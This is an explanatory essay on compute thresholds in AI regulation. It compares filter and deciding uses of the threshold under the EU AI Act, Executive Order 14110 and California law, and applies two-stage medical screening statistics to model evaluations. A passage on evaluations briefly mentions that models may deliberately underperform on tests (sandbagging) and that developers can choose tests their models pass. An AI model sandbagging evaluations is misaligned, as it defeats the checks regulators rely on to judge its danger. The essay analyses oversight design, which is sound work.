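# Training-compute thresholds in AI law: first filter or final test of regulatory status

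## What is a training-compute threshold, and what can a law use it for?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which training an AI model has legal consequences for the model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at 10^26, ten times higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California has since used the same figure in its law on frontier models, the most advanced models of their day.

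*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule". A measured quantity is compared with a fixed value, and those who exceed the value come under more scrutiny than those who do not. The definition does not specify how much more. A threshold of 10^25 operations may require a developer to notify a ministry, or it may make the training run illegal. An argument that justifies the notice may be far too weak to justify the ban, so one has to know what a threshold is used for before judging whether it is a good one.

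### Counting operations

The AI models these laws target are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts step by step as it processes training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values.

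A FLOP count is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s, the similar abbreviation chip makers use to rate their products, is a speed in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Two such chips would perform the same total in half a week. Executive Order 14110 used both measures. In addition to its threshold for models, it set a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters, in operations per second, which could apply to a data centre where nobody had yet trained anything.

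Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a finished model uses each time it answers a user. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of existing regimes, found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a short formula gives a good estimate before anyone switches on a chip:

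training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which developers cut the training text. The formula goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. The estimate ignores the work of relating each token to the text around it, which is a small share of the total unless the text is very long for the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues also left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Later researchers counted them, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines the discrepancy. For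 a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the choice barely changes the total.

Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The invented model is above a threshold of 10^25 operations and below one of 10^26. It is similar to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. The invented model's total is this high partly because it is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for each token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of theirs, and Erben and colleagues count only the parameters in use. If the invented model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, its total would fall to 4.8 × 10^24, below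 both thresholds.

A developer can also calculate training compute from hardware use. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. Its hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually achieve. Suppose the developer of the invented model has as many H100s as Meta used, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and achieves 40% of that peak. The cluster then performs roughly 6.6 × 10^18 useful operations per second and needs about 85 days to reach 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

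Neither method is exact, and the Commission asks only for a best estimate within a 30% margin of error. For the invented model, that gives a range of 3.4 to 6.2 × 10^25, all of it above the European threshold of 10^25. When a model is close to a threshold, the margin of error can determine which side it falls on, and so can the choice of what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on broad data, because the later stages have usually been small and developers repeat them often. The Commission also counts fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and the generation of synthetic training data that is not public. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a parent model whose abilities the developer passes on to a new one. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20%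 of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after pre-training. With that split, a model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training would be under the European threshold by Heim and Koessler's count, but over it, at about 1.1 × 10^25, if all the later compute counted too.

### Why lawmakers chose this number

The main attraction of training compute is that a developer knows it early. A company that plans to use thousands of chips for months has to budget for them, and Erben and colleagues think it can usually tell one to three weeks before pre-training begins whether the model will cross a given threshold. Test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a law can hardly demand care with training data from a developer who learns after release that the law applies. A compute threshold also singles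 out expensive projects. Heim and Koessler estimate that in 2024 the chip time cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments, so the invented model would have cost about $34 million. Few university groups or small companies can spend that much on one run, although a fixed threshold slowly comes within their reach as computation gets cheaper. Compute is also related to what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues found that language models' prediction errors shrink smoothly as compute grows, but how well compute tracks danger is much less certain.

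### Six uses of the same line

Laws range from doing almost nothing with a training-compute threshold to using it to impose a prohibition. The uses below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Use of the line | What follows at once when a model crosses it | What can still change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | The developer must tell a regulator about the model | Nothing needs to; the duty ends with the report |
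| 2. Examination | The developer or a regulator must test or assess the model | The findings decide whether further duties apply |
| 3. Presumption | The full duties apply | The developer can rebut the presumption by proving that the model does not belong in the class |
| 4. Joint condition | Nothing, unless the developer or model also meets another condition, such as a revenue or cost test | The other condition |
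| 5. Sole condition | The full duties apply | Nothing |
| 6. Permission or ban | The training run or the model is illegal, either outright or without a licence | A licence, if the law offers one |

A law's place on this scale depends on how much follows automatically when a model crosses the threshold, and on whether a model above it can get out or a regulator can bring in one below it. A procedure for getting out is an off-ramp, and a regulator's decision to bring in a particular model is a designation. The automatic effects distinguish a law that only requires a report from one that creates a presumption. Off-ramps and designations distinguish a presumption from a sole condition, since the two look identical to the developer on the day of crossing. If a law's text provides an off-ramp but no developer manages to use it, the law moves from presumption towards sole condition.

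The examples below apply each use in turn to the invented model, which was trained with 4.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. They assume a threshold of 10^25 unless a real law sets a different one.

Under a reporting rule, the developer only has to file a notice. Executive Order 14110 came close to this. A company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government, describe how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The order did not require such tests, though Heim and Koessler expected that a company with no results to share would look irresponsible. The invented model falls below 10^26 operations, so its developer would not have had to file a notice.

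If crossing the threshold starts an examination, specialists test whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur break into computer networks. If they find one, safeguards follow on the basis of that finding; otherwise the matter ends there. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose using compute to pick out the models that deserve a look, and a limit on dangerous capabilities to trigger safety measures. Environmental law has long worked in a similar way. Heim and Koessler note that an ecological risk assessment in the United States begins by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and a thorough study follows only if it does.

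A presumption reverses this order. The developer of the invented model has the full duties from the start and must argue its way out of them, as under the AI Act, where crossing 10^25 creates a presumption of "high impact capabilities". The difference matters when tests are inconclusive, which may well happen with a new kind of model. If the threshold only triggers an examination, an inconclusive result gives the regulator no basis for imposing further duties, whereas under a presumption the duties stay, because the burden of proof is on the developer rather than the regulator.

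Under a joint condition, a model's regulatory status depends on something besides its training compute. If the law also required annual revenue above $500 million, as California does for what it calls large frontier developers (its compute line is 10^26), a start-up with $50 million in revenue could train the invented model without incurring the duties, while a large company that trained an identical one would incur them. The additional condition can also concern what the model does. The EU uses a much lower line, 10^23, to help decide which models count as general-purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the model must also be able to generate language, images or video, and it doesn't count if it can only do something narrow such as transcription or weather forecasting. The invented model exceeds that line 480 times over, but a weather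 model trained with the same compute would still not count as general-purpose.

If compute is the only condition, the developer of the invented model has the same duties whether tests would show the model to be harmless or dangerous. The developer of a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations has none, even if that model is the more dangerous of the two. The advantage is that nobody has to argue about status, and a developer can work out whether the duties apply from the size of the model and the amount of training text before buying any computing time.

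The strongest use appears mostly in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, four of which include compute thresholds. It distinguishes strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Two of the four plans set strict thresholds for total training compute at 10^24 and 10^25, so nobody could lawfully train the invented model under either plan. The other two prohibit training only above 10^27 and regulate it from 10^25, so the developer could train the model under a licence or monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national law that would authorise only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems.

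The scale roughly ranks uses of a threshold by how much depends on the compute figure, and a use that ranks high can still impose light duties. A law that makes compute the sole condition for publishing a two-page summary burdens a developer less than an examination that takes months. Licensing is the hardest use to place, because crossing the threshold automatically blocks the training run, but an official then judges the application, much as in an examination, except that the developer has to wait for the decision. One law can also use several thresholds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes an American proposal of 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require registration and benchmark tests for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those trained with more.

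Writers on the subject often distinguish an initial filter, which only selects models for further examination, from a status-determining threshold, which fixes the legal duties by itself. These are the ends of a range, because being examined is itself a duty. Even under a pure filter, the compute number alone determines who must prepare a model for testing, pay for the tests and answer the regulator's questions. The invented model's developer cannot avoid the examination by arguing that the model is harmless, since the examination is meant to establish whether it is.

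Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter, but they would let the threshold trigger some precautions immediately, such as strong security around the model, provided the developer may drop them if tests find no danger. They read the AI Act similarly. Above its threshold, the Act requires evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity and the mitigation of systemic risks, unless the developer rebuts the presumption. Heim and Koessler argue that the evaluations should determine which mitigation measures a model needs. On that reading, the EU threshold determines that the developer must test the model, but is only a first filter for obligations that depend on the results.

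## Why do many researchers want compute used only as a first filter?

Of the measures Heim and Koessler considered, training compute is the easiest for regulators to use, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a particular model is. They therefore prefer to use it as a first filter.

Training compute is a practical first filter because it correlates with what a model can do, and a model that is better at chemistry or programming is also more useful to someone who wants to make a poison or break into a network. Compute is a single number, whereas the quality of training data, which also matters, has no agreed unit. Developers know how much compute they will use before training, so a law can require strong security from the first day of the run. Outsiders can check it too, since a company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design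 or data. Finally, compute is hard to cheat on because cutting it usually produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can make a model do badly on a benchmark, a standardised test of ability, without reducing its underlying ability.

In their revised paper of August 2024, Heim and Koessler roughly rank eleven possible metrics. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of cheating | Available before training | Ease of outside checks |
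|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the one for compute became less favourable within months. When Heim wrote an earlier version alone in April 2024, he rated compute's correlation with risk "medium to high".

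The correlation is imperfect because two models trained with the same compute can have very different abilities if one developer has better data or training methods. The harm an ability does also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. A regulator therefore cannot determine from a compute figure which safeguards a model needs, or whether it needs any. The figure can still justify requiring the developer to notify the regulator, evaluate the model's capabilities and assess its risks.

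The wording of this conclusion also changed during 2024. Heim's April version already described compute as an initial filter, but its headline claim was that compute should not be "the sole determinant for all regulations". That claim is weak because a law that set every duty by compute and company revenue together would satisfy it, even if nobody ever tested a model. The August revision is more specific: compute alone should not determine the measures that reduce a model's risks. A law can meet that condition and still use compute alone to decide who must report and test. Heim also allowed an exception where the threshold is very high and the burden light, such as a rule requiring cloud companies to check the identity of customers who buy enormous amounts of computing.

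### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

If compute does not determine which safeguards a model needs, the decision needs another basis. Koessler and colleagues assign different roles to three kinds of threshold. They borrow from risk management the idea of a risk acceptance criterion, a condition under which a dangerous activity may go ahead. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A risk threshold is a limit of this kind on the likelihood and severity of harm. It would be the ideal basis for decisions about AI, but nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably enough to depend on it.

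Koessler and colleagues would therefore base most decisions on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or pause. Risk thresholds would help set them. For example, a regulator might first decide how large an increase in the chance of a biological attack is tolerable. Specialists would then work out the steps by which an attacker could use a model, and estimate how much help with those steps would push the risk over the limit. That amount of help would become the capability threshold. Compute would only determine which models to test against that threshold.

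The filter view has support among lawyers and in the industry. Koessler and colleagues, who favour using compute as an initial filter, cite a law-journal article on the role of compute thresholds by Matteo Pistillo and co-authors at the Institute for Law and AI. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, describes thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to pre-select models for capability evaluations, reporting and incident monitoring. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, calls compute "at best" an initial filter, because a compute threshold can exclude small models with harmful abilities and leave evaluators with too many large, harmless ones. The brief concerns the safety policies that companies write for themselves, most of which use capability thresholds. The Forum is an industry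 body founded by several large AI developers, and it has a stake in the question because its members would bear most of the duties that a compute threshold triggers.

This agreement is less independent than the number of publications suggests. Heim co-wrote the law-journal article with Pistillo, and Koessler co-wrote both *Training Compute Thresholds* and the paper on risk thresholds. The Forum's brief and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast of how many models will cross the existing thresholds, both cite Heim and Koessler when they describe compute as a filter. The case for the filter view therefore depends much more on whether the original reasoning is sound than on how many people have repeated it.

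Some researchers who call compute thresholds a first filter mean something different from Heim and Koessler. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the pair when it describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for identifying models that should be regulated. There, a model that crosses the threshold is already subject to regulation, whereas for Heim and Koessler crossing it mainly leads to a closer look.

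### Is there a better second test?

An imperfect proxy can still be the right basis for a final decision. Age is an imperfect proxy for political maturity, yet countries use it to decide who may vote because nobody has a better test that is cheap and hard to abuse. If compute should only be a filter because it is an imperfect proxy, there must be a second test that identifies dangerous models better than compute does, and regulators and developers must be able to afford to run it on every model the filter selects.

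Heim and Koessler's own ratings give the first premise only limited support. They score capability evaluations only slightly higher than compute for correlation with risk, and much lower for resistance to cheating. When a tester fails to get dangerous help from a model, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt, since small changes in wording can greatly change the answer. Companies can choose tests that their models will pass. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

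These weaknesses matter mostly when an evaluation finds no danger. If testers watch a model give an amateur working instructions for an attack, they have much better evidence of danger than any compute figure could provide. Evaluations are therefore a better basis for imposing safeguards than for dropping the precautions a developer took while waiting for the results. In his April version, Heim gave this as a reason to keep compute in the system. Evaluations test for particular dangers, while a very large training run shows only that a lot of computation went into a model, which is a reason for caution about dangers nobody has thought to test for.

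*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that advocates a way to pause AI development internationally, takes this worry much further. It accepts that compute is an indirect proxy for risk, but proposes that a compute threshold trigger the pause directly, because evaluations can miss unknown failure modes. Evaluations would help governments set the threshold. This reverses the roles that Heim and Koessler assign to the two measures. Both sides agree that compute is imperfect, but they differ over how far to trust an evaluation that finds nothing, and presumably also over which mistake is worse. A needless pause deprives people of a useful model, perhaps for years, while mistakenly clearing a dangerous model could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. It is consistent for anyone who distrusts evaluations and thinks the second mistake is vastly worse to support using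 compute as the final test.

The total cost of the second test depends on how many models need it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, points out that a law without any filter would require costly evaluations of every new model. That would mean thousands of tests on models that almost certainly pose no serious risk, and many start-ups could not pay for them. A compute threshold limits the testing to a few companies that can afford it.

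The number of models above the threshold may not stay small. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. A regulator with a fixed number of specialists would have to examine each model less thoroughly, leave some of the work to the developers, or raise the threshold and accept that more models escape examination. Less thorough examination gradually weakens the argument for a filter, because if the examination becomes a formality, crossing the compute threshold settles the outcome in practice, even though the law provides for a second test.

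### Duties that suit a filter

Even as a first filter, compute alone can reasonably trigger a duty if the duty places little burden on developers whose models turn out to be harmless, can end once the results are in, or produces the information needed for the next decision. Reporting meets all three conditions. Testing is more burdensome, but without it there would be no results to act on.

The case for requiring security as a precaution is less obvious, because security can be expensive and a harmless model does not need it. But someone who steals a model's parameters during training keeps them whatever the evaluations later show, so requiring security only after the results would be too late to prevent the theft. If the tests find no danger, the developer has wasted some money on security and, under Heim and Koessler's proposal, can relax it.

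Other safeguards depend on the danger. A developer can filter requests about pathogens, restrict who may use a model's hacking abilities, or keep the parameters private so that nobody can remove the protections. A compute figure of 4.8 × 10^25 doesn't show which of these the invented model needs.

A ban on release is the measure least suited to a first filter. If compute alone triggers the ban, it remains even after every test has shown the model to be harmless. Koessler and colleagues reject compute as a condition for whether a risky activity may go ahead, and Transformer's article likewise opposes letting it determine whether a company may release a model. A temporary hold on release until the evaluations are complete is easier to defend, since the findings can end it. But the evaluations have to finish within a reasonable time, because a hold with no deadline, run by a regulator with too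 few testers, would affect a developer much as a ban would.

### Hooker's objection

The fullest criticism of compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who at the time led Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Hooker grants that larger models have often been better, but argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing too fast for any fixed threshold to track risk.

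Part of the evidence is that some small models beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, a model from Hooker's own lab with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than about parameter count, because a small model trained on far more text can use as many operations as a large one. Still, Hooker gives several reasons why the same amount of compute now produces better models, including cleaner data, better training methods, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one.

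Developers can also improve a model after training, for instance by letting it reason step by step or search for documents before it answers. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Heim used the same range in April 2024 but concluded that regulators should set the threshold based on what models can do with such improvements, and leave a safety margin. He did not expect the improvements to make up for several generations of growth in compute. His approach works as long as the gains stay roughly within the margin. If a later technique had the same effect as 100 times more compute, a threshold with a 20-fold margin would be too high, and the regulator might not find out until after the technique was in use.

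Hooker's deeper objection is that nobody can predict the scale at which a dangerous ability will appear. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, but they are much less reliable for the abilities that worry lawmakers. Skill at writing code has grown fairly predictably with compute, but other abilities have grown erratically, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than a hundred models. Neither the American nor the European threshold came with a scientific justification for its level. Executive Order 14110 also set a lower threshold, of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that much compute, and Hooker saw no sign that models of this kind were clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological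 data below half of the training set.

The usual reply is that these objections count against using compute as the final test, but much less against using it as a first filter. Heim and Koessler want a second test because they already accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. The reply works for large harmless models, because the filter flags them, the evaluations find no danger, and the downside is some unnecessary testing.

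A compute filter misses small dangerous models, and the second test cannot correct the mistake because nobody evaluates a model that the filter has let through. Below the threshold, compute therefore still decides a model's regulatory status. Hooker argues that as small models improve, some that ought to be audited will escape because they fall below the threshold. Hooker also doubts that the science supports using exact compute thresholds alone, even as a first filter to sort models by risk for further scrutiny. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, likewise suggests alternative or additional ways to choose which models deserve that scrutiny.

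Hooker's alternative is also a filter. It would combine compute with other measures, such as tests of biological knowledge or general ability, into an index of risk, and regulators would audit the highest-scoring 5 to 10% of models. The cut-off would move automatically as models change, much as the European Union's poverty-risk line, set at 60% of median income, moves with incomes. The index would catch a small model with alarming test results, if someone had run the tests. But test results are available only after training, and a developer could not know its model's rank until competitors had released theirs. The index would therefore be of little use for deciding which training runs need strong security from the start, though it would be better than compute at identifying dangerous finished models.

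Transformer's article defends the compute filter better than the usual reply does. It limits the filter to what it calls anticipated risks, meaning dangerous abilities that no model has yet but that some model may soon acquire. The most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a new danger will probably appear first in one of the largest. On this view, a filter can miss many small models and still work, as long as it catches the first model with a new ability. Better methods will later bring the same ability to models trained with less compute, and a fixed threshold will not catch them. The article leaves open whether the threshold should then rise or fall.

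That makes the defence strong for early warning and much weaker for lasting control. There is evidence from 2026 on how quickly dangerous abilities spread to models below the threshold. Transformer's article suggests counting more kinds of compute, or extending the duty to evaluate to any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. It admits that the second idea is a bit of a fudge. Someone would have to evaluate a small model to find out whether its abilities are similar, and the filter was supposed to make that evaluation unnecessary.

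Later researchers mostly still support using compute as a first filter, but they expect less of it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds compute most useful as an initial metric for choosing models that need oversight and evaluation. It adds that better data and new designs can make a model more capable without more compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises lawmakers to be ready to replace both the metric and the threshold number. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that defining frontier models too broadly would burden relatively harmless ones with unnecessary regulation.

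*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up Hooker's objection and adds that fine-tuning an existing model typically needs less than 1% of the compute used in its original training, so a company can change what a model does without noticeably increasing the total. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers training compute a useful pre-screen for models that may be highly capable, but not a way to govern them after training. If a developer can make a model much more capable a year after release by giving it more time to reason, an evaluation from the week training ended may no longer describe the model people are using. A law that relies on a compute filter then needs another event, such as a major upgrade or a serious incident, to trigger a new evaluation.

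## How does screening in two stages work?

Two-stage screening gives everyone a simple test, then gives a more demanding test only to those the first one flags. Doctors have long screened for HIV and hepatitis this way, using a quick test first and a second one to confirm positive results. When a law uses compute as an initial filter, the compute figure is the first test and a capability evaluation is the second. Most of the statistical findings about two-stage screening in medicine also apply to AI models, but some depend on assumptions that hold better for patients than for companies.

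### How to measure a test

In *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) explain the basic measures with a study of 2,162 men who had raised blood levels of PSA, a protein from the prostate gland. All the men had a biopsy, which Monaghan and colleagues assume gave the right answer. The cheaper test was PSA density, the PSA level divided by the size of the gland, and a result of 0.08 or more counted as positive.

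Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test flags. Of the 499 men with significant cancer, 489 tested positive, so the sensitivity was 98%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears. The test cleared 263 of the 1,663 men without significant cancer, so the specificity was 16%. The base rate is the share of real cases in the whole group, here 23%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are real cases. The test flagged 1,889 men, and 489 of them had significant cancer, so the positive predictive value was 26%. A test can therefore catch nearly every significant cancer even though about three in four of the men it flags don't have one.

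The positive predictive value follows from the other three measures:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

When real cases are rare, even a small error rate among the many harmless cases produces a lot of false positives. Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, describes this problem in tropical diseases that are close to elimination. If 1% of people are infected and a test has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only half of the positive results are correct. Raising specificity increases that share a great deal more than raising sensitivity, which barely changes it. If dangerous AI models are also rare, a single imperfect test will mostly flag harmless ones.

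### An invented group of 200 models

Suppose developers train 200 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. The figures are invented, and the example treats every model as either dangerous or harmless. A compute threshold flags 40 models, of which 8 are dangerous. An evaluation catches 90% of the dangerous models it examines and raises a false alarm on 10% of the harmless ones. A regulator could rely on the threshold alone, evaluate only the flagged models, or evaluate all 200.

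| Scheme | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models regulated | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute decides alone | 8 | 2 | 32 | 0 |
| Compute, then evaluation | 7.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 40 |
| Evaluation of every model | 9 | 1 | 19 | 200 |

The fractions are averages over many such groups. With compute alone, only 20% of the regulated models are dangerous. The second stage raises that share to 69% by clearing about 29 of the 32 harmless models, but it also wrongly clears an average of 0.8 of the 8 dangerous ones.

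Evaluating every model catches a larger number of dangerous models than the two-stage scheme, but it also produces about six times as many false alarms, because the 10% error rate applies to all 190 harmless models instead of 32. The 160 extra evaluations find 1.8 more dangerous models, or one for every 89 evaluations. Among the flagged models, it takes fewer than six evaluations to find one.

### Why the second test cannot recover a miss

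Under the two-stage scheme, a regulator catches a dangerous model only if compute flags it and the evaluation then raises an alarm. If the errors of the two tests are independent, the joint sensitivity is the product of the two separate ones:

joint sensitivity = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The false-positive rates multiply in the same way. The compute threshold flags 32 of the 190 harmless models, or 16.8%, and the evaluation wrongly flags a tenth of those, so the combined rate is 1.7%. Because each stage multiplies the rates by at most one, adding a stage can reduce false alarms but cannot increase the number of dangerous models caught. Even a perfect evaluation would catch only the 8 dangerous models that the threshold flagged and would miss the other 2.

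Two-stage screening can miss many cases when the first test is weak. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated Covid-19 testing in 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 were infected. They assumed that a rapid test caught 70% of infections and a laboratory test 90%. Compared with giving everyone the laboratory test, using it only to confirm positive rapid tests cut the number of laboratory tests from 100,000 to 16,400 and false positives from 1,600 to 48. But it also cut the number of infections found from 18,000 to 12,600.

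The cheaper test normally comes first to reduce the total cost, but the order does not change these accuracy figures, since 0.7 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.7.

Newborn screening in Minnesota shows the same weakness. The state tests every baby for congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormone disorder, by measuring one hormone, then runs a more detailed analysis only on samples above a cut-off. *Neonatal Screening for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia in Turkey*, which discusses Minnesota's 11 years of experience, reports that the two-stage method doubled the overall false-negative rate. Seven of the missed babies never had the second analysis because their first result was in the normal range. The second analysis missed four more.

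### Why a filter should sit lower than a deciding line

Moving a cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. In the prostate study, lowering the cut-off from 0.08 to 0.05 raised sensitivity from 98% to 99.6% but reduced specificity from 16% to 3%. Raising it to 0.15 instead reduced sensitivity to 72% but raised specificity to 57%.

*Modelling a two-stage adult population screen for autosomal dominant familial hypercholesterolaemia* offers a closer parallel to a compute threshold. The screen is for an inherited cholesterol disorder. Its first stage uses a number, the level of LDL cholesterol in the blood, and its second is genetic sequencing. At a cut-off of 5.0, the first stage catches 35% of cases and flags 7% of healthy people. At 4.0, it catches 65% of cases but flags 35% of healthy people. If a high cholesterol reading led straight to a diagnosis, the lower cut-off would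 misdiagnose all the healthy people it flagged. If the reading were only a filter, they would go on to a genetic test, which would clear most of them.

In the invented group of models, suppose a lower compute threshold flags 80 models instead of 40, and that 9 of the 80 are dangerous. If compute decides alone, the lower threshold catches one more dangerous model and regulates 39 more harmless ones. With an evaluation as the second stage, it requires 40 more evaluations and, on average, catches 0.9 more dangerous models and raises 3.9 more false alarms. Lowering the threshold has much smaller drawbacks when compute is only a filter, because the second stage corrects most of the first stage's false positives. It corrects none of the false negatives, so the first stage should be set to avoid those. Gass likewise recommends a highly sensitive test first and a highly specific one second. Starting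 from the legal requirements, Heim and Koessler similarly conclude that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal.

### When is one more evaluation worth its cost?

How much lower to set the filter depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a model with a given amount of training compute is dangerous. Let L be the loss society avoids by regulating a dangerous model, F the cost of regulating a harmless one, and c the cost of an evaluation.

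If no evaluation is available, regulating a model is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the harm from failing to regulate a dangerous model, and F is the harm from regulating a harmless one. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability above which acting is worthwhile as 1/(r + 1), where r is the harm from wrongly failing to act divided by the harm from wrongly acting, or L/F here. The flagged models in the example have a 20% chance of being dangerous, so regulating them on compute alone is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is more than four times as bad as regulating a harmless one.

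If an evaluation is available, it is better than leaving the model alone when:

p × sensitivity × L > c + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × F

The left side is the expected benefit of catching a dangerous model. The right side is the cost of the test plus the expected cost of a false alarm. Suppose regulating a harmless model wastes $10 million, catching a dangerous one avoids a loss of $90 million, and an evaluation costs $1 million. Without an evaluation, the regulator should act when the probability of danger exceeds 10%. With one, it should start testing at 2.4%. If a lower compute threshold adds 40 models and one of them is dangerous (2.5%), evaluating them is just worthwhile. The regulator should compare the 2.4% with the probability of danger among the added models, which is well below the average for all the models the filter flags.

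When training compute alone determines a model's regulatory status, lowering the threshold raises the total cost of missed dangerous models, evaluations and needless regulation from $500 million to $800 million. Under the two-stage scheme, the total barely changes, going from $324 million to $322 million.

Doctors deciding about tuberculosis similarly test at a lower probability of disease than they require for treatment. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) report thresholds derived from doctors' choices in hypothetical cases of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, testing was worthwhile from an 8.2% probability of tuberculosis, while the threshold for treating without a further test was 79.6%.

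The gap closes as evaluations become more expensive. With the invented costs, an evaluation priced at $7.2 million would never be worth buying, whatever the probability of danger. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated the highest price worth paying for a malaria test in Burkina Faso. For young children in the rainy season it was €0.44, but the test cost €0.71, so they recommended treating feverish children without testing. They add that a test is useful only if its result can change the decision, and cite earlier studies in which health workers prescribed malaria drugs despite negative results. An AI regulator that keeps every duty in place after a reassuring evaluation gains little from it, except perhaps a better idea of which safeguards the model needs.

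There is also an upper limit to the range in which testing makes sense, because an evaluation can wrongly clear a dangerous model. Evaluating first is better than regulating at once only when:

(1 − p) × specificity × F > c + p × (1 − sensitivity) × L

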